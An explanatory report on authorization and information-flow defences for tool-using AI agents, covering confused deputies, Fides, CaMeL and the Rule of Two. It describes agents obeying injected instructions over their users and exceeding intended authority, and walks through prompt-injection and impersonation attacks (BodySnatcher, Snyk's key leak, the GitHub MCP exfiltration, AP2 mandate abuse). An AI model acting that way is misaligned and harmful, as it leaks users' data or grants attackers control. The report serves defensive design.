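The analyst first lists the parties involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent itself, any other agents it calls and the services that carry out its tool calls. The analyst then adds anyone who writes content the agent reads and the suppliers of its tools.

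For each action the agent can take, the analyst then records:

1. which parties may request it;
2. whose credentials carry it out;
3. what proves that the request came from one of those parties.

A log-in is only part of the third entry, because it shows who someone is but not whether they are allowed to have the agent take this particular action.

Finally, the analyst compares what the user is allowed to do, what the agent is allowed to do, and what anyone who can write to the agent's context could do through it if the model obeyed them. Such a person could often do everything the agent can. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that agents by default act as a single party with full access to all their tools and data, even when an attacker may be controlling them.

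### An HR assistant with its own account

Suppose a company's HR assistant answers employees' questions and summarises job applications. It accesses the personnel database through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

| Party | Whose salary can they see? | Whose pay can they redirect to another bank account? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Their own | Their own |
| HR officer | Everyone's | Their own |
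| Agent's service account | Everyone's | Everyone's |
| Job applicant, if the model obeys text in the application | Everyone's | Everyone's |

The flaw is the permission in the last cell of the service account's row. Nobody at the company may redirect a colleague's pay, so no legitimate request needs that permission. The company can remove it and have the agent change bank details with the asking employee's own permissions. The applicant can then no longer redirect everyone's pay, even if the model is as easy to trick as before.

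The salary column is harder to fix, because the agent needs to see everyone's salary when an HR officer asks. If an ordinary employee asks for the same list, the database receives a query from an account that is entitled to the answer. The employee's log-in proved who they were to the chat program, but that proof never reached the database. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses this request to define a "confused deputy". With R as the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the failure occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

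(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

### Hardy's compiler

The term is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

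Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which it was using. It was supposed to use the operators' permission for the statistics and the customer's permission for the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, and it could. The output code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. An agent's owner can cause the same kind of failure by connecting one more account, without changing any code.

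Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because some customers had good reasons to write to that directory and it held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

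### When the deputy is a language model

Like the Tymshare compiler, an agent holds permissions from its owner, acts for its user and can apply one party's permission to another party's request. Surapani and colleagues identify three differences. First, the model's choice depends on the wording of its context and can vary between runs. Second, the agent's authority comes through a longer chain of people, programs and services. Third, the hostile request can arrive inside a document, whereas Tymshare's customer entered the file name in the place meant for it.

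According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), training makes the problem worse because developers generally do not train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. Even a model that did question this would often lack the information to answer. The text of a request for salaries, for example, does not show what the database would allow the sender to see.

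When an agent's model holds several capabilities at once, hostile text can still influence how it combines them. Surapani and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that a system built strictly on capabilities leaves no channel for hostile text to borrow unrelated authority. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code would have used one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. But a model with one capability for the salary list and another for sending email chooses how to combine them after reading the job application. Capabilities still help by limiting the model's options, and they work best if ordinary code gives the model only the capabilities it needs for one task at a time.

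### BodySnatcher

A confused deputy wrongly uses its authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. An agent can also misidentify the person it is serving because the proof of identity it accepts is worthless. The security company AppOmni found such a case in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal work, and named it BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot could take messages from outside programs such as Slack. For its newer AI agents, ServiceNow added connections that identified the outside program by a fixed secret, which was the same for every customer, and the person by an email address. Anyone who knew the secret could give an administrator's address, and the platform would treat the rest of the conversation as the administrator's without requiring a password or a second proof such as a code from a phone.

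On its own, this gave an attacker little. AppOmni judged the risk "relatively minimal", since the chatbot followed fixed scripts and sent its replies to an address the attacker did not control. But the same interface could also start AI agents. In AppOmni's demonstration, the attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends a message in an administrator's name. It calls up an internal routine that starts agents and names the Record management agent, an example that ServiceNow had supplied to its customers. This agent can create records in any table of the database.
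2. The message tells the agent to create a new user and then give that user the administrator role. The agent needs the new user's identifier for the second step and already has it from the first, so the attacker never has to see a reply.
3. The agent asks for confirmation before creating the user. The attacker cannot see the question but waits eight to ten seconds and sends "Please proceed".
4. The attacker confirms the role in the same way, resets the new user's password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logs in as an administrator.

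The model carried out a clear instruction from someone the platform had identified as an administrator, so the attack needed no prompt injection or trick of wording. The confirmation step failed because it accepted an answer from the same unverified identity that had made the request. Sending the question to the real administrator through a separate channel would have helped.

According to its timeline, AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the secrets and removing the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) was published on 12 January 2026. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported that ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The entry in GCVE, another public vulnerability catalogue, lists the exploitation status as "none".

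AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells protection for ServiceNow's agents and so has an interest in that ranking. Its account of how the two weaknesses combined is more useful. An analyst needs both the GCVE entry, which classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges and so describes the agent, and ServiceNow's advisory, which describes impersonation. A review of the chatbot alone would have found a weak log-in with minor consequences, and a review of the agent alone would have found a powerful tool that only administrators could direct.

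AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever an outside account is linked to a ServiceNow account, reviewing agents before release, and switching off unused ones. The last measure matters because the agent used in the demonstration only had to be active, not deployed to any chat channel.

### Four remedies compared

Designers can limit borrowed authority in several ways, each more effective against some failures than others. The table shows how four of them apply to three cases: an employee who asks for everyone's salary, a hostile job application that the agent reads for an HR officer, and BodySnatcher.

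| Remedy | Employee asks for all salaries | Hostile job application | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts with the user's own permissions | Blocked | The applicant can borrow only the officer's permissions | No effect, because the attacker passes as an administrator |
| Credentials cover one task | Blocked, if the system checks the employee's rights before issuing them | The applicant can borrow only what the summary requires | Blocked, if chat users cannot request a task that creates administrators |
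| The user signs a delegation | Blocked, because the employee cannot delegate a right they lack | The applicant can borrow only what the officer signed for | Blocked, if signing requires a key that only the administrator holds |
| Code outside the model checks each call against a policy | Blocked, if the policy considers who is asking | Blocked, if the policy forbids the call | Blocked, if the policy forbids creating administrators from chat |

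Where a user is present, the simplest remedy is for the agent to act with that user's permissions. Many services already support this through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. But the limits are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission can let an agent make transfers but cannot restrict it to transferring $100 to Bob. A newer extension can include such details, but each call then needs its own permission, which brings back the constant approval prompts.

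#### Credentials for one task

Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, dates from the 1970s. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs when assigning the work. An agent given only those permissions has no other credentials to misuse, however well it reasons.

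This protection depends on estimating the right permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that the estimate can be too narrow, which stops the work, or too broad. An attacker can also cause a wrong estimate. In Snyk's example, the developer's message quoted a hostile description of a code change, so software that derived permissions from that message would also have read the attacker's words.

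Credentials should also expire when the task ends. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a helper agent that still holds a working token after the user has cancelled the job. Surapani and colleagues explain that a time limit solves only part of this problem, because a token can outlast a short task or expire in the middle of a long one.

#### Signed delegation

Signed delegation uses tokens that specify what the holder may do, for how long and on whose behalf. The signature prevents the holder from changing these limits, and any token made from the original can only be narrower. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built such a system and tested it in 2,000 simulated cases where an attacker had taken over a helper agent. The attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential.

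Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of that drop means little because it depends on how many actions the simulation contained. They stress that the attacker's reach stays the same as the organisation adds systems. They work for a company that sells access control for agents. The test assumed that the checks worked and that every program had proved its identity. When they let the attacker present another program's identity, a stolen token worked. BodySnatcher began with the same kind of identification failure, so signatures add little if the system issues them based only on an email address.

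MCP's authorisation rules from July 2026 tie each token to one server, which stops a server from reusing it elsewhere. But the rules do not require an agent to narrow its authority when it passes a task on.

#### Policies checked outside the model

Ordinary code that enforces a policy can check the values in a tool call as well as the tool's name. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three popular software packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks whether the user has authorised the values in a call, such as the account that receives a payment.

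Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, compares such values with a list that the operator wrote and the model cannot alter. It blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because such a value is never greater than the limit. The tests were small and the designer ran them, so they are evidence that the check is useful but do not show that it is impossible to bypass.

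A fixed list suits a merchant with one bank account, but it is harder to write for an assistant whose tasks keep changing. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy for each task and ordinary code enforce it. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

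If P is the current policy, P′ the proposed one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts a change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The new policy may allow only what the old one allowed. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, checks this. Any expansion needs approval, including the legitimate one that Alice's email requires. The approver must decide whether Alice, but not the stranger, may request these actions, which is the first entry in the analyst's record.

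On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of simulated tasks, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The results therefore reflect how well the model wrote policies, since the guarantee about expansions gives no protection when the system approves them all. When people reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a user would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every command.

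### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user delegate shopping to an agent by signing a "mandate" that authorises a purchase. A user who will be away can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs for a specific purchase within them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of the protocol and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated those eight threats in five attacks.

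In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A shopping agent drafts a payment mandate for the user to sign, and a helper agent is supposed to warn the user if the mandate goes beyond the request. However, a change to the helper's instructions lets it accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80 and that the shop will name the recipient of the payment at checkout. The shopping agent sets an $80 limit in the mandate and doesn't restrict the recipient. The helper raises no warning, the user accepts the merchant's explanation and signs, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera.

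Every signature is valid. The attack works even if the approval screen shows the $80 limit, so an attentive user could have refused. But the user was relying on the agent to notice the difference, and the merchant had written the text that persuaded the agent. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code reject any limit above the one the user stated. They also recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and indicate if the mandate leaves the recipient open.

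Another attack exploits an unsigned field that describes how risky a payment is. A thief with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent, which uses the field to report a low risk and claim that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. In the test system, the companies handling the payment accepted the agent's own claims and skipped the real check. Aviv and colleagues would accept this information only with a signature from an authorised source other than the shopping agent.

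### Misuse of authority that the agent should have

All four remedies remove authority that an agent does not need, but they cannot prevent it from misusing the authority it does need. Shi, He and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires. For example, a seller might trick an agent into preferring its product to others that also meet the user's request, and the purchase would still go to a permitted shop at a permitted price. An agent can also misuse authority it needs without any attacker. The agent that cancelled paid bookings by mistake had been asked to cancel bookings and needed permission to do so.

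Permissions that are each correct can also combine to allow something nobody meant to allow. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that reads a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and from these infers a relationship that appears in none of them. Snyk's build agent needs to read build logs and comment on a project's issues, and it leaked passwords from the logs in a public comment. An authority table for that agent could be correct in every cell and still not show the leak, because it lists what the agent may read and where it may write, but not which text from the logs ends up in the comment.

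## How does tracing information flow reveal an exfiltration path?

An exfiltration path is a sequence of steps that carries sensitive data to an outbound channel an unauthorised party can read. An authority table shows only the two ends of the path. To find out whether they connect, an analyst can label every piece of data and track which labels enter the agent's context at each step.

### Two labels and a rule for combining them

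An information-flow label is a tag on data that records how far its source is trusted and who may see it. The method goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 article *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to LLM agents. Each item gets two labels:

- The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). An item is untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it.
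- The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the item.

A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which any two labels have a "join", written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, the join of trusted (T) and untrusted (U) is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U), so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the overlap between the two sets of readers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

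Anything in the context can influence what the model writes next. Each time the agent reads an item, therefore,

new context label = old context label ⊔ item's label.

Everything the model then writes, including its choice of tool and the arguments, inherits the context's label. This rule is cautious because nobody can track precisely which words influenced the output. If the model reads ten documents and uses only one, its answer still gets the labels of all ten.

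### What a tool call must satisfy

Costa and colleagues describe two conditions that ordinary code can check before a tool runs. Let I be the integrity of the context, S the people who may read everything in it, and R the people who will be able to see the tool's output.

- **Trusted action:** I = T.
- **Permitted flow:** R ⊆ S, meaning that everyone who will see the output may already read the data behind it.

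The trusted-action condition applies to calls with consequences, such as making a payment or changing a record. The permitted-flow condition applies to calls that send data. R is the list of recipients for an email, and everyone for a public web page. Neither condition applies to a call that only reads internal data.

Checking only for permitted flow prevents the agent from sending data to anyone who lacks the right to read it, even if an attacker takes control of the agent. If a system checks only for trusted action, the agent may send secrets out when a trusted instruction leads it to, on the assumption that the user intended this. Deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label in this way is called declassification. Requiring both conditions gives the strongest protection but blocks the most legitimate work.

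### The build-failure agent, step by step

Snyk's sample agent has two tools. `fetch_build_logs` reads a software build's private logs, and `post_issue_comment` writes in a public discussion thread about the project. The agent's standing instructions are to find the cause of a failed build, post a helpful summary and "include relevant details from the logs".

The developer's request quotes the description of an outside contributor's pull request, or proposed code change. The description contains an instruction for the agent to include all environment variables in its comment. These are settings a program receives when it starts, and they often contain passwords and keys. In Snyk's record of the run, the agent fetched the logs and posted a comment explaining that an authentication module was missing, followed by the company's keys for Amazon's cloud service, the payment company Stripe and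 the code-hosting site GitHub.

The rules above fit the example well, although Snyk does not use formal labels. The analyst first labels every item that can enter the context.

| Item | Who could have written it | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The agent's owner | T | Everyone |
| The developer's own words | The developer | T | Everyone |
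| The pull request description | The outside contributor | U | Everyone |
| The build logs | The build system, and any code it ran | U | The company's developers |

The logs are untrusted even though they come from an internal system, because the build ran the contributor's code, which can print any text into the log.

The analyst then follows the run and updates the context's label.

| Step | Context's integrity | Who may read everything in the context | Result of the check |
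|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with its standing instructions | T | Everyone | – |
| The developer's message arrives with the description | T ⊔ U = U | Everyone | – |
| The model asks for the logs of build 1234 | U | Everyone | Allowed, because the call only reads internal data |
| The logs arrive | U ⊔ U = U | Everyone ∩ developers = developers | – |
| The model asks to post a comment on issue 42 | U | Developers | Blocked |

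The comment fails both conditions. The context is untrusted, so the contributor may have influenced the decision to post. The audience is everyone, not just the company's developers.

The result depends heavily on how the software labels the developer's message. Costa and colleagues treat users' messages as trusted and public by default, so the contributor's description becomes trusted as soon as the developer pastes it into a message. If the owner also labels the logs as trusted because they come from an internal system, the context is still trusted when the model asks to post. Only the permitted-flow condition can then stop the agent from posting the keys publicly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that allows a call that sends data out if it meets either condition. With these two wrong labels, that policy would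 let the agent publish the keys. The interface therefore needs to let the developer attach the description as a separate item with its own label.

### The same leak without an attacker

Suppose there is no hostile description and the build ran only the company's own code. The context stays trusted throughout, but when the logs arrive, its permitted readers narrow from everyone to the developers, so posting a comment still breaks the permitted-flow condition. A model told to be thorough could accidentally copy a key into its summary.

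The condition also blocks a harmless comment such as "The authentication module is missing", since the agent learned this from the private logs. Enforced strictly, it would stop the agent from ever posting a useful summary. The owner has to arrange a controlled release of some of the data, and has several ways to do it:

- The log tool can remove credentials before it returns the text, and the owner can label the rest as public. This works only as well as the tool recognises secrets.
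- A separate model with no tools can read the logs and choose one of eight standard causes, which ordinary code turns into a comment. A choice among eight carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so leaking a 240-bit key would take at least 80 comments.
- A person can approve the exact text of each comment.
- The agent can post in a private thread instead. Then R is the developers, and nothing needs to be released, but the outside contributor doesn't learn why the build failed.

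GitHub (2025) added a partial check of this kind to its MCP server. The server scans tool calls involving public repositories (project folders anyone can read) for credentials, which are what Snyk's attacker wanted. A log may also contain customers' names or the title of an unannounced product, which a search for keys and passwords isn't designed to catch.

Snyk's three questions, about reasoning, data and authority, each correspond to part of the label calculation. The integrity label changes to U before the agent has called any tool, and from then on context can become a command. The set of readers limits where the data may go. The agent's standing permission to write in public determines R. The owner can close the path without using labels by removing this permission, but the agent can then no longer do half its job.

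### The lethal trifecta

Labelling every item takes work, so an owner about to connect another tool may want a quicker test. The best known comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), which gives a name to the combination Willison had recognised in EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

The build-failure agent has all three. Willison lists 17 reported cases in commercial products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Suppliers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a supplier cannot do this for users who assemble their own agent from several MCP servers, so Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three.

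An owner trying to avoid an exfiltration path can easily overlook an outbound channel. Van hamme and colleagues consider a malicious customer who emails the booking platform's support address with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent reads the email, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. Running the agent's shell in a container without network access stops it from uploading the records by command. But the records can still leave through the email tool, which runs outside the container, or through an image address in the agent's Telegram reply, because the Telegram app loads the image automatically. The researchers found the risk unchanged until they also restricted who the agent could email and removed web addresses from its replies.

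The trifecta covers only data theft. For example, the hostile web page that made the booking agent run a ruinous database query would have done its damage without any data leaving the system. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and welcomes Meta's attempt to fill it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, says that an agent should have at most two of the following properties within a session:

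- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must either have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, or start a new session with an empty context. Meta presents the rule as a way to limit the worst consequences of prompt injection until somebody can reliably detect it.

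The owner of the build-failure agent could comply by removing any one of the three properties. Without A, the agent would handle only pull requests from employees. Without B, it would see only logs that contain nothing private. Without C, it would draft comments for a person to post. Meta's examples include a travel assistant that asks before it books anything (keeping A and B), a research assistant whose browser holds none of the user's log-ins (keeping A and C), and an internal programming agent that reads only text by approved authors (keeping B and C).

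Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. An agent might research a question on the open internet and then, after losing its ability to communicate, look at internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the internet is still in the context when the private data arrives.

The first version of Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". In a section added to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. One of the rule's authors replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private ones, so an agent without B can change only things that matter little. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

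The reply deals with the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. If B includes every system where a change could do serious harm, the owner has to judge the possible harm before deciding whether the agent has B. That judgement is much of the threat modelling that a quick test was meant to avoid.

The rule has other gaps. The agent that cancelled paid bookings by mistake had only B and C at the time, as did the build-failure agent that leaked a key with no attacker involved. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. Because the rule counts properties within a session, it can also miss a hostile instruction that the agent saves to memory in one session and recalls in another, unless the owner counts recalled notes as untrustworthy input.

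### Toxic flows and the GitHub case

Both of these tests treat the agent as a whole, whereas toxic flow analysis, published by Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of Snyk, looks at sequences of tool calls. It graphs the orders in which an agent could use its tools. For each tool, it records how trustworthy the content is, how sensitive the data is and whether the tool could send data out, then it scores the sequences that would break security. Invariant Labs included a preview in MCP-scan, a program that examines the MCP servers on a user's computer.

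The company's main example is a case it had published two months earlier. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and who owns one public repository and several private ones. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue, or bug report, in the public repository, which anyone may do. The issue contains instructions for an AI agent.
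2. The user asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue and follows it by fetching information from the private repositories.
4. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository and writes the private information into it, where anyone can read it.

In the demonstration, the pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time.

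One server supplied all three parts of the trifecta, and its code worked as designed. The attacker's issue made the context untrusted, and data from the private repositories limited its permitted readers to the user. A public pull request then violated both conditions, as the comment did in Snyk's example. GitHub's later search for credentials would probably not have caught the leaked salary.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. Ordinary code can enforce this rule by comparing the repository named in each call with the one in earlier calls. The rule stops the attack, but it also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories. It would not have stopped Snyk's leak if the logs and the public issue had belonged to the same project.

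The announcement of toxic flow analysis gives no figures for missed paths or false alarms. The result depends on the properties assigned to each tool. GitHub's server can use the same tool to read public or private files, so a single rating for that tool will be too strict for some calls or too lax for others. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for examining agents but places it in the consultancy's "Assess" category, for techniques worth exploring.

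The table compares the tests on three cases. The middle case assumes that the agent reads only trusted text.

| Test | Hostile pull request description | Key leaked by accident in a summary | Web page that triggers a ruinous database query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Flagged | Missed | Missed, because no data leaves |
| Rule of Two | Flagged | Missed, because the agent has only B and C | Flagged |
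| Toxic flow analysis | Flagged, if the tools' properties are right | Flagged only if the analyst counts any flow from private to public as toxic | Flagged only if the analyst counts damage as well as theft |
| Labels with both conditions | Blocked | Blocked, along with harmless summaries | Blocked |

An owner can apply the trifecta and the Rule of Two in minutes, before installing anything. They are good at identifying agents that need closer study, but they can't distinguish a dangerous agent from one in which private data never reaches the outbound channel, because they cover which capabilities an agent has and not how data flows between them.

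### Fides

Fides, the system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, enforces label conditions while the agent runs. An agent that simply adds each tool result to its context soon becomes unable to act, since one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. Fides avoids much of this by keeping such results out of the main model's sight:

1. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context, Fides stores it in a variable. The main model sees only a name such as `#read_emails_0`.
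2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. The content keeps its own label.
3. If someone has to read the content, Fides gives it to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
4. If the main model needs the content to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, and the context takes on that variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

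If a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the main model plans to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the result. The main model never reads the emails, so their contents can corrupt the summary but cannot change the recipient or add a step. An owner who can't accept a corrupted summary must also require the content of the outgoing message to be trusted.

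Some tasks depend on what the emails say, such as creating a calendar entry if one of them asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can then answer only yes or no. Fides records this limit in the label, and a policy may let the main model act on an untrusted yes or no even if it forbids acting on untrusted text. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but could influence the plan only through that one bit.

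Hiding text from the planner would not by itself protect the build-failure agent. The quarantined model would read the hostile description and the logs together, and could put the keys into its summary. The main model's decision to post would still count as trusted, so the either-or policy that Kolluri and colleagues describe would allow the comment unless the owner had listed its text among the arguments that must be trusted. The permitted-flow condition therefore has to apply to this tool in every case.

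### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, which contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. For the security test, they paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The completion figures are for runs without an attack.

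| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks stopped every attack for both kinds of agent, and Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with the same checks. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, the gap grew to 16 points. Fides did worse than the ordinary agent in travel, where the policy allows many tools to run in an untrusted context and the variables only made the tasks harder for GPT-4o. With o1, Fides's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, so a current one may handle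 the variables better.

The zeros come from a manual recount. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded cases where the policy blocked the call or allowed it by design, and cases where the attack changed only the wording of an answer. A zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but a user could still have received a misleading summary.

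The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in a field wrongly marked as trusted. An owner setting up a real agent does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. The attacks were fixed in advance too, though this matters less than it did for the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. A label check does not depend on what the hostile text says, so an attacker cannot get past it by rewording the text and has to find a wrong label or a gap in the policy instead.

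### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a related system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL corrects a weakness in Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" design, in which one model plans and another, without tools, reads untrusted text. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the weakness with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so they cannot change the plan. But the other model can return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent then sends the document to the attacker.

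In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records which values came from which others. If the program takes a recipient's address from untrusted notes, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the recipient against a policy. It allows a document to be sent if the address is already known to be trustworthy, and otherwise it can ask the user.

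Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas the main model in Fides can read a variable's contents and accept the tighter restrictions that follow. A fixed plan like CaMeL's is enough for Snyk's agent, which always fetches the logs, summarises them and posts a comment.

Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but they do not consider prompt injection solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and asking users for approval can cause approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the work on CaMeL and Fides, report a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, Fides lost more than 30% in the Slack setting.

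### Counting the questions an agent asks

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Fides, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems. A protected agent scores a failure whenever the policy blocks a call. The unprotected agent beside it may do anything, although in real use it would have to ask a person before each risky step. They propose to measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions:

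TCR@k = (1/n) × |{i : task i is completed and vᵢ ≤ k}|

Here n is the number of tasks and vᵢ is the number of calls in task i that the policy would refer to a person. TCR@0 counts the tasks the agent finishes alone, and TCR@∞ counts those it finishes with unlimited help. Earlier studies compared TCR@0 for protected agents with TCR@∞ for unprotected ones.

Prudentia is an agent that runs on top of Fides. The main model in Fides is not given the policy, so it often attempts tool calls that the policy forbids. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the label of its own context, and requires it to write a justification before opening a variable. The model can also ask the user to endorse an item, which declares it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten entries that each need a consequential tool call, the user can give one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

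On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall. On WASP, a set of tests for web agents, it needed none. The evaluation used runs without attacks and assumed that the person would approve every request, so it measures how often the agent requests approval, not how well people judge those requests. Endorsement makes each judgement matter more, because a user who overlooks one hostile entry in the to-do list approves it along with the other nine.

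Prudentia has no equivalent way for a user to declassify an item permanently. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because the decision to release private information depends on the situation, and they prefer to ask the user about each call. The build-failure agent would therefore still need a person's approval, or one of the release methods above, for every public comment.

A second successor, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), applies the approach to agents that operate a computer. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), finds that this kind of tracking still slows agents down substantially, which makes it impractical where users expect a quick response. The survey lists rules for safely relaxing labels as an open problem.

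### Labels that become too restrictive

A context's label can only become stricter as the agent reads. This is why the share of Slack tasks the ordinary agent completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Fides has the same problem. In one task, the user had already named the Slack channel, but GPT-4o requested a list of channels anyway, and the list made the context untrusted for the rest of the task.

In other tasks, the restriction is correct but stops the agent from doing what the user asked. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. Fides blocks the payment because someone else may have written the file. No labelling scheme can determine whether the user meant to trust that file, so the user has to specify this.

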